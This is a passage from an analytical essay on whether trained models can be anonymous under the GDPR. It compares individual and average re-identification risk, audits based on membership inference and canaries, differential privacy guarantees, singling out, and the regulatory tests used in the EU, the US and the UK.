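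Paragraph 36 affects models more severely than tables. If a data set mixes anonymous and personal data, the EDPB treats all of it as containing personal data unless the holder handles the parts separately. A hospital can delete Berg's row from a table and publish the rest, but it can't remove Berg's record from a model in the same way, because all the records jointly shaped the model's parameters. One exposed patient therefore probably brings the whole model under the GDPR. The hospital could retrain without Berg's record, but another patient might then become the most unusual one in the data.

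The right to data protection belongs to each person, so an outlier keeps it even if 9,999 others are safe. Developers can fairly object that this makes anonymity almost unattainable for accurate models. If high accuracy requires some memorisation of rare cases, as Feldman argued, a useful model trained on enough people's data may always expose someone. A developer whose model fails the anonymity test can still release it by complying with the GDPR. The rule is most burdensome for developers who publish a model's parameters, because they can't recall the copies or control what people do with them.

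### Testing the rules on particular attacks

The rules are easiest to compare on cases where average success is low. The table describes four ways of exposing patients in a data set of 10,000. In the first two, discussed earlier, a hospital publishes one full record that is detailed enough to identify the patient. The record is either always Berg's or chosen at random. In the other two, an attacker recovers the same ten patients' records every time. One attacker has a ranked list of guesses and submits only the top 12, while the other guesses about every patient and can't tell which guesses are right.

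| Case | Average risk | Highest individual risk before release | Share of the attacker's claims that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital always publishes Berg's record | 0.01% | 100% | 100% |
| Hospital publishes one record drawn by lot | 0.01% | 0.01% | 100% |
| Attacker with a ranked list | 0.1% | 100% | 83% |
| Attacker who can't tell which guesses are right | 0.1% | 100% | 0.1% |

The fixed victim is the simplest case. Berg's risk is 100%, the reader of the release knows that the record is genuine, and every passage leads to the conclusion that the release contains personal data.

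The EDPB's test in paragraph 43 applies to the data that someone holds, not to the procedure that produced them. The lottery therefore fails the test even though each patient's risk beforehand is only 1 in 10,000, because once the hospital publishes a record, the person it describes is identifiable. The hospital can know this before the draw, since every possible result contains someone's full record. The legal outcome is the same for the lottery and the fixed victim, even though differential privacy with a large enough δ permits the lottery.

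Ordinary training is harder to judge, because a method that rarely reveals Berg's record may still have revealed it in the one model the hospital has. Until the hospital tests that model, the average over training runs fairly describes Berg's risk, but it would no longer apply if an attack on the model succeeded.

The attacker with the ranked list also defeats a claim of anonymity. Under paragraph 87, a technique's result need only be close enough, and the confidence in it high enough "in the circumstances at hand", for someone to distinguish people and treat them differently. An attacker who is right about 10 of 12 people can do that.

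The paragraph leaves unclear whether confidence means how often the attacker is right or how sure the attacker has reason to be. The two can differ, as in Dick and colleagues' uncalibrated ranking of census records. If the attacker's own knowledge matters, an organisation may supply the missing confidence by publishing an honest audit of its release, as the Census Bureau did. The EDPB says an attacker may use information about the anonymisation process, so a developer can't safely assume that audit figures will stay unknown.

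### The attacker who cannot tell

The last row of the table resembles Example 20 in the Guidelines. In that example, an organisation uses data on all the employees of a large employer to infer their salaries. It succeeds for one employee but can't tell, except by guessing, whose salary it got right. The EDPB concludes that the technique isn't effective enough to violate its rule against inference, because it doesn't identify anyone with sufficient confidence.

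This is consistent with paragraph 87, which requires confidence as well as accuracy, but it is harder to reconcile with the Opinion. Berg's record comes out of the model every time, so the likelihood of extracting it is 100%, and paragraph 43 doesn't require the attacker to recognise it. The EDPB also writes in paragraph 37 of the Opinion that extracted personal data may be inaccurate because it is statistically inferred. If a wrong guess about Berg can be personal data, it is odd to exclude a correct one because it appears among wrong ones.

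The texts are consistent if extracting data means obtaining something the attacker can use. An attacker with 10,000 guesses, 9,990 of them wrong, has learned almost nothing about any particular patient. This reading also matches the EDPB's definition of identification, which depends on being able to treat people differently. The EDPB probably intends it, although its example is unclear because it describes the inference as successful "with a significant confidence" and then states that the organisation cannot tell where it succeeded.

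Even on this reading, Example 20 offers little shelter, because the attacker's ignorance has to hold up against every reasonably likely means:

- An attacker can train models on similar people and find out which kinds of record the attack recovers reliably. If patients with a unique diagnosis are nearly always recovered, the guess about Berg deserves high confidence, even if the attack is right only 0.1% of the time overall.
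- An attacker may be able to check guesses elsewhere. Someone who obtains ten candidate passwords for Berg's account, only one of them right, can try all ten.
- Some people can profit from weak evidence. If an insurer knows that 30 of 100 flagged customers have an illness that affects 1% of the population, it gains by charging all 100 more, though a blackmailer might find the same list useless.

The insurer's case also shows why the required confidence depends on the circumstances. A wrong inference harms the 70 healthy customers. Whether their treatment counts as a failure of anonymity depends on the level of confidence an authority requires, and the EDPB hasn't set one.

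### No number for "insignificant"

The EDPB doesn't define "insignificant" numerically in either document. This omission matters most for large data sets. If a model contains records of 50 million people and each has a one-in-a-million risk of exposure, an authority may call every individual risk insignificant, yet about 50 people would be exposed on average. The draft Guidelines require an insignificant likelihood for each person, so they seem to set no separate limit on the total. A threshold for the chance that anyone is exposed would be nearly impossible to meet at that size.

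The legal likelihood also combines the chance that anybody mounts the attack with the chance that the attack then succeeds, which researchers usually treat separately. An attack with a 50% success rate may leave Berg's overall risk low if only three supervised employees can reach the model. Experiments and formal guarantees address the chance of success, so an authority must also judge how likely an attempt is. The Court's emphasis on time, cost and legal bans mostly concerns the likelihood of an attempt.

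A third difficulty is that some guesses succeed without the model. The EDPB therefore counts an inference as meaningful only if it relies on the data in question and could not come from general knowledge or facts about the whole population. If a bank's records show that people with certain attributes tend to default, and the bank applies this to a new customer, the records may still be anonymous. Like the effect of inclusion, this test separates learning from Berg's record from learning about people like Berg. The EDPB proposes doing this through a comparison with and without the person's records.

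A footnote in the Guidelines comes closest to defining how large the difference must be. To count, an inference should produce a significantly different belief about the person, one "on which an action could turn". For an evenly split yes/no field, an insurer might well act on the 73% confidence that differential privacy allows at ε = 1, but would rarely act on the 55% it allows at ε = 0.2. The footnote therefore supports small values of ε when the attacker may already know almost everything else about someone, but the EDPB doesn't specify a value.

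### A judgment that depends on who holds the model

The same parameters can be anonymous in one place and personal data in another, because different people have different means. The EDPB allows authorities to expect different levels of testing for a public model, which unknown people can attack by unknown methods, and an internal one that only employees can use. Assessments of both must still consider people who gain access without permission.

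The EDPB illustrates such an assessment with a research institute that keeps a table of diagnoses with each patient's sex, year of birth and shortened postcode, and deletes the original data. Anyone who knows these three facts about a patient, and knows that the patient is in the table, can link the table to that person. Close relatives may know all this. The institute considers access by staff, hackers, accidental recipients, public authorities and anyone who gets the data from them. It concludes that a relative is extremely unlikely to get the table, because a leak is already unlikely and the leaked table would also have to reach a relative.

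If the institute published the table, relatives could download it, and that conclusion would fail. The same is true of a published model, because even a guarantee with ε = 8 gives almost no protection against a relative who lacks only one yes/no fact about Berg. A hospital may have good reasons to leave relatives out of its assessment if it keeps the model on a secure internal system, but not if it publishes the model. The same training run can therefore satisfy the law when the model stays internal and fail to satisfy it when the model is published.

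The assessment also depends on the holder's role. If a contractor runs a model on a hospital's behalf, the EDPB assesses the data from the hospital's perspective, even if the contractor couldn't identify anyone. If a university receives the model for its own research, the EDPB assesses the data from the university's perspective.

These conclusions can become outdated as attacks improve and more information about people becomes available, so the EDPB recommends repeating the assessment periodically. If the likelihood of identification is no longer insignificant, data that were anonymous become personal again, and whoever is using them becomes accountable. For a published model, this could affect thousands of holders, many of whom did not help train it and cannot test it.

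### The American and British tests

US health-privacy law also raises the question of whether risk should be judged on average or for each individual. The Privacy Rule, issued under the health-insurance law HIPAA, lets a hospital treat data as de-identified if a qualified expert determines that the risk is "very small" that an anticipated recipient could use it to identify an individual it describes. The expert must consider that the recipient could combine the data with other reasonably available information, and must document the methods and results.

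The rule refers to identifying "an individual", but the expert judges the whole data set, and the rule doesn't specify how to combine individual risks into one judgment. For the release that always exposes Berg, an expert would find a risk of 0.01% by averaging over patients, but 100% by taking the highest individual risk. Taking the highest risk fits the wording better, because the release can be used to identify an individual. In 2012 guidance, the US Department of Health and Human Services stated that no single number defines "very small", since the risk depends on the recipient and the data. The rule is also limited to anticipated recipients, whereas the EDPB includes unauthorised and malicious ones.

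US hospitals' second option is to remove 18 kinds of identifier, such as names and full dates of birth, provided they don't actually know that what remains could identify someone. This option doesn't require them to measure the risk to the average patient or to Berg.

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's definition of personal data when it left the EU. In its March 2025 guidance on anonymisation, the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, asks whether the risk of identification is "sufficiently remote". One way to find out is the motivated intruder test, in which the organisation imagines or hires a reasonably competent person who starts without prior knowledge and tries to identify an individual from the data. The intruder succeeds by correctly identifying one person, but the test's conclusion is about the release as a whole, and the regulator sets no numerical limit on the risk.

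The British test may also underrate attacks on models, because it assumes an intruder with ordinary research skills and no specialist expertise such as hacking. Training a reconstructor network has required such expertise until now, but coding agents can increasingly do that work. The hardware can also be ordinary, since Maciazek and Allison needed only a consumer graphics card. An organisation that applies the test to a model in 2026 should probably assume that the intruder has an AI agent.

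### A definition under negotiation

The consultation on the draft Guidelines closed on 30 October 2026, and the EDPB may still revise the passages about unequal protection and the unrecognised salary. Meanwhile, EU legislators are renegotiating parts of the GDPR itself. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws (*Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2025). Among other things, it would have changed Article 4(1) so that data someone could use to identify a person would not necessarily be personal data. A European Parliament summary describes the aim as greater certainty about when an organisation can treat data as non-personal.

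The EDPB and the EDPS opposed the change in a joint opinion in February 2026. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported their argument that a definition should state what personal data is, not what it isn't. They also opposed letting the Commission decide by secondary legislation which coded data no longer count as personal. The EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that the amendment would significantly narrow the concept of personal data.

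The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. It kept the existing definition of personal data but added standards for pseudonymisation, the replacement of names with codes, according to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. An earlier draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), included a paragraph on what happens when an organisation passes coded data to someone who can identify the people behind it. The European Parliament had not agreed its own position by then. Marina Kaljurand, one of the two members leading its work, opposes changing the definition, Tar reported in July in *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker* (2026).

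The Commission's version would matter most to companies that use other people's models. A company that could not extract records itself could more easily treat a model as non-personal, even if specialists elsewhere could reconstruct Berg's record from it. This version would change which attackers a holder has to consider, but the risk from those attackers would still have to be insignificant for every person in the data.

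## What evidence can show that a model meets an individual standard

A hospital that claims its model is anonymous has to show that the risk is insignificant for every patient, and the EDPB hasn't specified what evidence is enough. The hospital can attack its own model, targeting a sample of patients, artificial records or every patient. It can also train with differential privacy and offer a proof. A successful attack can refute the claim of anonymity, but how strongly a failed attack supports it depends on which records the hospital targeted and how.

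### Testing a sample

Suppose a health service trains a model on a million patients' records. It picks 3,000 of those patients at random, tries to reconstruct each one's record and recovers none. If the attack worked against 0.1% of all the patients, a sample of 3,000 would miss every one of them only about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰). The service can therefore be 95% confident that the attack works against at most about 0.1% of patients, but that could still be about 1,000 people.

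Such a test nearly always misses smaller groups. If the attack works against ten patients, the sample includes none of them 97% of the time. If it works against only one, the service would have to test 950,000 people to have a 95% chance of finding that patient.

The result also covers only the attack that the service used. HAMP, one of the five defences that Aerni and colleagues tested, replaces a model's confidence scores with random ones that keep the classes in the same order. A standard attack relies on those scores, so it finds little even if the model has memorised a great deal. Attacks that use only the predicted label can get around this masking.

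### Planting records

An evaluator who plants canaries looks for the worst case directly instead of relying on a sample to include it. Aerni and colleagues got 32,000 trials from 500 canaries and 64 models. The canary was absent in about half of the trials, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% meant about 16 false alarms, enough to estimate the rate. With only one canary, the same number of trials would have required 32,000 models.

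A successful canary attack can also reveal a faulty proof. Under differential privacy with δ = 0, an attack's true-positive rate can't exceed e^ε times its false-positive rate. If an attack identifies 40% of canaries at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the ratio is 400, so ε must be at least about 6. A developer who advertised ε = 1 has probably made a mistake in the mathematics or the code.

A failed attack shows only that these canaries were safe from it. Mislabelled photographs make strong canaries for ordinary training but are useless for testing a defence that ignores labels. Aerni and colleagues adapted their canaries to each defence by hand, and they describe finding strong canaries systematically as an open problem. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) adds that real records may be more or less vulnerable than the canaries.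 It also cites recent results showing that audits based on a single training run, which need the least computation, have fundamental limits.

In *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data*, Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues (2025) asked a panel of 13 experts to agree on how to measure privacy in artificial records. The panel recommended scoring every record instead of a subset chosen in advance, because evaluators often guess wrongly about who is vulnerable. Golob and colleagues' finding that cell suppression exposed people in the majority more than rare people supports this. The panel's concern applies to choosing among real patients, but canaries show what a training method can do to a strange record, whether or not the hospital has such a patient.

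### Scoring every patient

To score every patient, as Knolle and colleagues did, a hospital trains many models on random halves of its data and, for each patient, compares the models trained with that patient's data to those trained without it. The hospital can use the same models for every patient, so the computing time depends mainly on how many it trains. Jälkö and colleagues used 4,096 models as their reference. If each model takes an hour to train, training that many takes about 171 days on one machine.

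A hospital needs fewer models if it uses the attack score from earlier sections, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means a perfect attack. But this score can hide rare leaks. If one training run in 100 reveals with certainty that Berg is in the data, and the other 99 reveal nothing, Berg's score is only 0.505.

Chance also inflates the highest score when an audit uses few models. Suppose a model leaks nothing about any of 10,000 patients, so everyone's true score is 0.5. With 64 models, chance moves each estimate by about 0.07 in either direction, and the highest of the 10,000 will typically be near 0.78. With 4,096 models, it will be near 0.53. If a hospital audits with few models, the highest score it reports may therefore be due to chance.

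Jälkö and colleagues found another source of error in how evaluators choose training sets. Evaluators usually draw them all from one fixed pool of records. If each set is half the pool, any two sets share about half their records, so the resulting models are more alike than models trained on fresh samples of the population. The scores then vary too little, which makes the gap between the two groups look more significant than it is.

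If each training set contains a fraction q of the pool, the estimated variance is about 1 − q times the true variance. Suppose the average scores with and without Berg's record differ by 1, and each group of scores has a standard deviation of 1. Berg's true attack score is then 0.76, but training sets that each contain half the pool give an estimate of 0.84.

Dividing the measured variance by 1 − q corrects this without training more models. It can overcorrect, as it did on the Adult census data, because some of the variation comes from the randomness of training and not from the choice of records. Jälkö and colleagues therefore also offer a version that separates the two sources, which requires training models at two values of q.

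Whether the higher figure, 0.84, is an error depends on what the attacker knows. It is right for an attacker who knows the pool and so faces the smaller variation. The corrected figure applies to an attacker who knows only the population. Guépin and colleagues found the same kind of difference when they fixed the actual data set.

Jälkö and colleagues also examined pooling everyone's scores and applying one threshold to them. An evaluator who does this and reports a false-positive rate of 1% has achieved that rate only on average, and some people's rates may be far higher. The method overstated average vulnerability in all their experiments. When they first rescaled each person's scores so that the scores without the record followed the same bell curve for everyone, the estimate from 64 models came close to the reference figure. Rescaling corrects the average estimate, but they warn against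 using it to judge the most exposed person.

### Average, maximum or share

After scoring its patients, a hospital has to decide what to report. In *RAPID*, Templ, Thees and Müller (2026) propose reporting the share of people about whom an attacker would be confidently right, and they leave the confidence threshold to policy. The table compares this kind of summary with the average and the maximum for three invented sets of 10,000 patients.

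| Individual risks | Average | Maximum | Share above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| 100 patients at 100%, the rest at 0% | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| One patient at 100%, the rest at 0% | 0.01% | 100% | 0.01% |

The average does not distinguish the first two rows. The maximum does, but it does not distinguish the last two, although one has a hundred times as many victims. The EDPB's standard also treats those two rows alike. The share captures the difference, but a hospital that rounds to one decimal place would report the last row as 0.0%. Reporting the number of people above the threshold is safer.

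Templ and colleagues say that their measure shows how often inference succeeds, not whether a person's inclusion matters, so it also differs from an audit of inclusion. In one test, they trained a model on an artificial version of a European income survey and used it to predict the marital status of the real people, with 82% accuracy. Someone's age may reveal much about their marital status whether or not they took part in the survey. Templ and colleagues also say that the result is not a worst-case bound.

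Pilgram and colleagues' panel recommended comparing attacks on people in the data with attacks on people outside it, and treating the risk as too high only if both the gap and the attacker's absolute accuracy exceed their thresholds. An attack that scores 0.9 on people in the data and 0.6 on others has the same 0.3 gap as one that scores 0.4 and 0.1, but a score of 0.4 is worse than guessing.

After three rounds of voting, the panel had agreed on ten of its eleven recommendations, but not on a proposed threshold for membership inference. Some members thought any default figure would be inadequate, partly because one evaluator may report an average and another a maximum. For now, an authority has no agreed threshold to compare a hospital's audit results with.

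### What a proof covers

A proof of differential privacy covers every patient and every attack, including patients nobody tested and attacks nobody has invented yet. The guarantee holds only at the stated ε and δ and for the stated privacy unit. As an earlier section showed, a large ε guarantees little to someone about whom the attacker already knows almost everything.

The panel agreed that ε is not an adequate measure of risk unless it is close to zero, and that developers should run the same attack tests on differentially private releases as on any others. Two of the 13 members were unsure, and comments suggested accepting "small" values. Pilgram and colleagues reply that researchers have called values from 0.1 to almost 10 small or acceptable.

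A larger ε can still provide useful protection. For the state-level census tables, Kulynych and colleagues put the worst-case gain at 52 points, but an attacker trying to infer a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000 could gain less than 0.001 points. A developer can therefore turn a large ε into a concrete limit, but has to name the fact that needs protecting and justify the baseline chance of guessing it.

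The review *Anonymization* describes a mismatch between differential privacy and the law that no choice of ε removes. Differential privacy is a property of the method, so its guarantee holds no matter who obtains the model, whereas the law treats anonymity as a property of the data that depends on context. A hospital that has proved its model differentially private must still explain to an authority why its ε is small enough, given who might obtain the model.

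### Singling out as a mathematical test

*Towards formalizing the GDPR's notion of singling out* (Cohen and Nissim, 2020) is the most developed attempt to bridge this gap. It starts from singling out, the one means of identification that Recital 26 of the GDPR names. In its model, the records in a data set are drawn independently from a population. An attacker sees the release and writes a description, such as "vegan, born in March". The attack isolates someone if exactly one record in the original data fits the description.

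Isolating one person can't count as a breach by itself, because an attacker can do it without looking at the release. In a data set of 365 random people, the description "born on 15 March" fits exactly one person about 37% of the time. Altman, Cohen and colleagues (2021) conclude that any theory of singling out based on current regulatory guidance has to allow for such a baseline.

The baseline depends on how specific the description is. If a description fits a fraction w of the population, it isolates someone in a data set of n people with probability

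n × w × (1 − w)^(n − 1)

Cohen and Nissim imagine an attacker who guesses that exactly one person in a dataset is a vegan concert pianist who speaks Dutch and was born on 15 March. If one person in 10 million fits that description, the guess has about a 0.004% chance of being right for a dataset of 365 people. An attacker who isolates someone 10% of the time with descriptions this rare must be learning from the release, even though 10% is far below the 37% chance of isolating someone by naming a birthday alone.

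Cohen and Nissim call this attack "predicate singling out." A release is secure against it if every attacker has only a negligible probability of isolating a person with a description whose weight w is negligible. "Negligible" here means shrinking faster than any fixed power of 1/n as the data set size n grows.

A single exact count, such as the number of diabetics, passes this test even though it isn't differentially private. But somewhat more than log n counts can fail it together, because an attacker can use each count to learn a little more about one record. In the longer first version of the paper, Cohen and Nissim (2019) also describe two releases that fail as a pair. One contains a secret key computed from part of the data, and the other contains a patient's record encrypted with that key. Each is safe alone, but anyone with both can read the record.

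Their best-known result concerns k-anonymity, a common way of preparing tables in which the publisher blanks or coarsens values until every row is identical to at least k − 1 others. Nissim (2021), in *Privacy*, gives an example with four patients, two of whom appear as people in their thirties with a lung disease and a postcode starting 1234. Real tables have many more columns, so the description of a group usually fits almost nobody outside it. For a group of five, the attacker adds a criterion that one such person in five meets, and the combined description matches exactly one person 41% of the time. For large groups the figure is about 37%. Nissim reports that later attacks by Cohen approach 100% on tables with coarsened values.

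Nissim concludes that k-anonymity doesn't meet the GDPR's legal standard for anonymisation. This contradicts the 2014 opinion of the EU's advisory body on data protection, which held that k-anonymity removes the risk of singling out but that differential privacy "may not". The EDPB's draft Guidelines replace that opinion without settling the disagreement. Their first criterion requires that no combination of values in the released data be unique to one person. A k-anonymous table would meet it, but would still have to pass the EDPB's tests for linkage and inference. Cohen and Nissim look for descriptions that isolate someone in the original data, rather than for unique rows in the release.

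Differential privacy prevents predicate singling out. Cohen and Nissim prove this by showing that such an attack would be a form of overfitting. For δ = 0, the basic reasoning uses the limit for one named person from the section on differential privacy. Without Berg's record, the attacker's description would fit Berg with probability at most w, so with the record the probability is at most e^ε × w. The attacker can succeed by isolating any of n people, so the probability of success is at most n × e^ε × w.

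For the 365 people and the vegan pianist, this comes to 0.01% at ε = 1. At ε = 8 it is 11%, which doesn't rule out the attacker who succeeds 10% of the time. The theorem holds for any fixed ε because w eventually becomes small enough to offset e^ε. It doesn't establish which ε is low enough for a particular hospital.

Cohen and Nissim deliberately made their test weaker than the law by assuming that records are independent and that the attacker has no outside knowledge. A method that fails the test can't anonymise everything it is claimed to, but one that passes may still fall short of the law. Kulynych and colleagues drop both assumptions. Their attacker knows every record but one and has to find a description that fits the missing record and none of the others. Their general upper bound on reconstruction also applies to this attack.

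### The regulator's comparison with and without a person

Paragraph 71 of the EDPB's Guidelines sets out how to establish whether an inference about someone depends on their data. Ideally, the assessor traces how the inference works. If the processing is too opaque for that, as it usually is with a neural network, the assessor can follow paragraph 71(b) and produce the release twice, once from the original data and once after removing everything about that person. If the inference works only on the first version, the release relates to the person.

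A footnote applies this to a man named John Smith. An attacker may still infer something about him from the version without his records, perhaps because the data include people who live in the same city. If the inference works equally well on both versions, it comes from facts about the population, not from his data.

This is the effect of inclusion described in the section on individual risk, and differential privacy is based on the same comparison. The EDPB's comparison removes all of a person's data, whereas a typical differential privacy guarantee covers one record at a time, so in this respect the EDPB asks for more than many developers provide.

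Paragraph 71(b) is much narrower in scope, however. It concerns one person, one data set and one inference, while differential privacy limits the difference for every person, data set and inference at once. A hospital that runs the comparison on Berg's diagnosis therefore learns nothing about Berg's other secrets or about other patients.

The EDPB also does not account for chance. Two training runs on identical data produce different models, so an attack may happen to recover Berg's diagnosis from one model but not from another. To apply the paragraph sensibly, a hospital has to train many models with Berg's data and many without, and compare how often the attack succeeds on each set. This is a per-person audit, with the cost and noise problems described above.

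Even then, the hospital needs to know how large a difference is too large. The paragraph treats an inference as either possible or impossible, but an audit is more likely to find that an attack succeeds 80% of the time with Berg's data and 60% without it. The EDPB's only guidance is the footnote about a change in belief that someone could act on. A small ε keeps the difference small enough for everybody, provided it covers all of a person's data. If an attack succeeds 60% of the time without Berg's data, it can succeed at most 64% of the time with it at ε = 0.1, but could succeed almost always at ε = 8.

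The comparison also requires the original data. If a developer has aggregated the information and deleted the originals, the EDPB lets it argue instead that the inference could have come from general knowledge. A developer that plans to delete its training data would do better to run the comparison first.

### The sceptics' case

Some researchers think this demand for evidence rests on an exaggerated view of the threat. Domingo-Ferrer (2025), in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, argues that European regulators treat publishing a model like publishing its training data, even though an attacker would first need an attack that works outside the laboratory.

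Domingo-Ferrer gives the example of a neighbour called Neil. Suppose an attacker knows a few facts about Neil and finds that a matching record was in the training data. Unless the data cover the whole population, the record may belong to someone else with the same attributes, so Neil can plausibly deny being there. If several records match and their incomes differ, the attacker doesn't learn Neil's income either. Domingo-Ferrer also cites a review that found no membership attack that was reliable and needed only a reasonable amount of computation against an accurate model that wasn't overfitted.

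He is equally doubtful about reconstruction. Guessing a record with 64 bits of unknown information is as hard as guessing a 64-bit encryption key. Attackers can shorten the search by trying common combinations first, but guessing those correctly reveals the least. Attacks that work backwards from gradients need access to the training process, which outsiders rarely have. An attacker who produces a plausible record has no objective way to check it without the original data.

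The deniability argument is sound for an attacker who knows only Neil's age, sex and job. It is much weaker for one who holds a stolen scan or a full set of blood results, because nobody else is likely to have the same scan or results. The EDPB requires only enough confidence to treat someone differently, not certainty. The gradient argument does not apply to attacks that need only the finished parameters, such as Maciazek and Allison's on small data sets. Guesses are hard to check, as the EDPB accepts in its example of the unrecognised salary, but attackers can sometimes estimate their own error rate by simulation, as Cherubin did.

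The main disagreement is about outliers. Domingo-Ferrer compares two studies of simpler defences against memorisation. One planted random sequences in the training data of language models and found that only differential privacy eliminated memorisation. The other, a review of differential privacy in machine learning, used a standard membership test and concluded that ordinary measures against overfitting could offer a better balance. He considers the first study's estimate pessimistic because random sequences are probably outliers and so easy to detect. He is right about the typical person, but a standard that protects each person must also protect outliers, which is a reason to prefer the first study.

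Sceptics have better evidence that protection reduces accuracy. Domingo-Ferrer notes that meaningful differential privacy can cut accuracy by ten percentage points or more. Aerni and colleagues report that reaching very high accuracy on CIFAR-10 without outside data currently requires settings for which ε exceeds 100 million. A hospital that could release only models with a small proven ε might have few useful ones to release.

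The same training, which has almost no formal guarantee, protected canaries better than any of the five defences that have none, at similar accuracy. This result doesn't prove that a model trained this way will withstand the next attack, but the training is a reasonable precaution for a hospital that can't accept the accuracy loss from a small ε.

Restricting access helps too, because the law counts only the means that people are reasonably likely to use. The EDPB describes a company that publishes the total pay of its six engineers, €550,000. An internal report shows that five of them earn €480,000 in total, so anyone with both figures can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. If only a few managers can read the report, only they can make the inference. A hospital can similarly limit access by keeping a model on its own systems, but the EDPB warns that access controls don't make data anonymous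 by themselves. The hospital still has to consider what the people with access could do, and the EDPB recommends safety margins in case their capabilities grow.

Within those limits, a patient-level audit before release is useful evidence. Domingo-Ferrer, despite his doubts, co-wrote the consensus paper that recommends testing every record. If the audit finds that Berg is exposed, the hospital can retrain with more noise or keep the model in-house. If it finds no exposed patients, the hospital has shown that the attacks it tried don't work on its patients, which may be enough for a model that 20 clinicians use under supervision. But once a hospital publishes the parameters, outsiders can try attacks it never tested, and only a proof with a small ε covers those.
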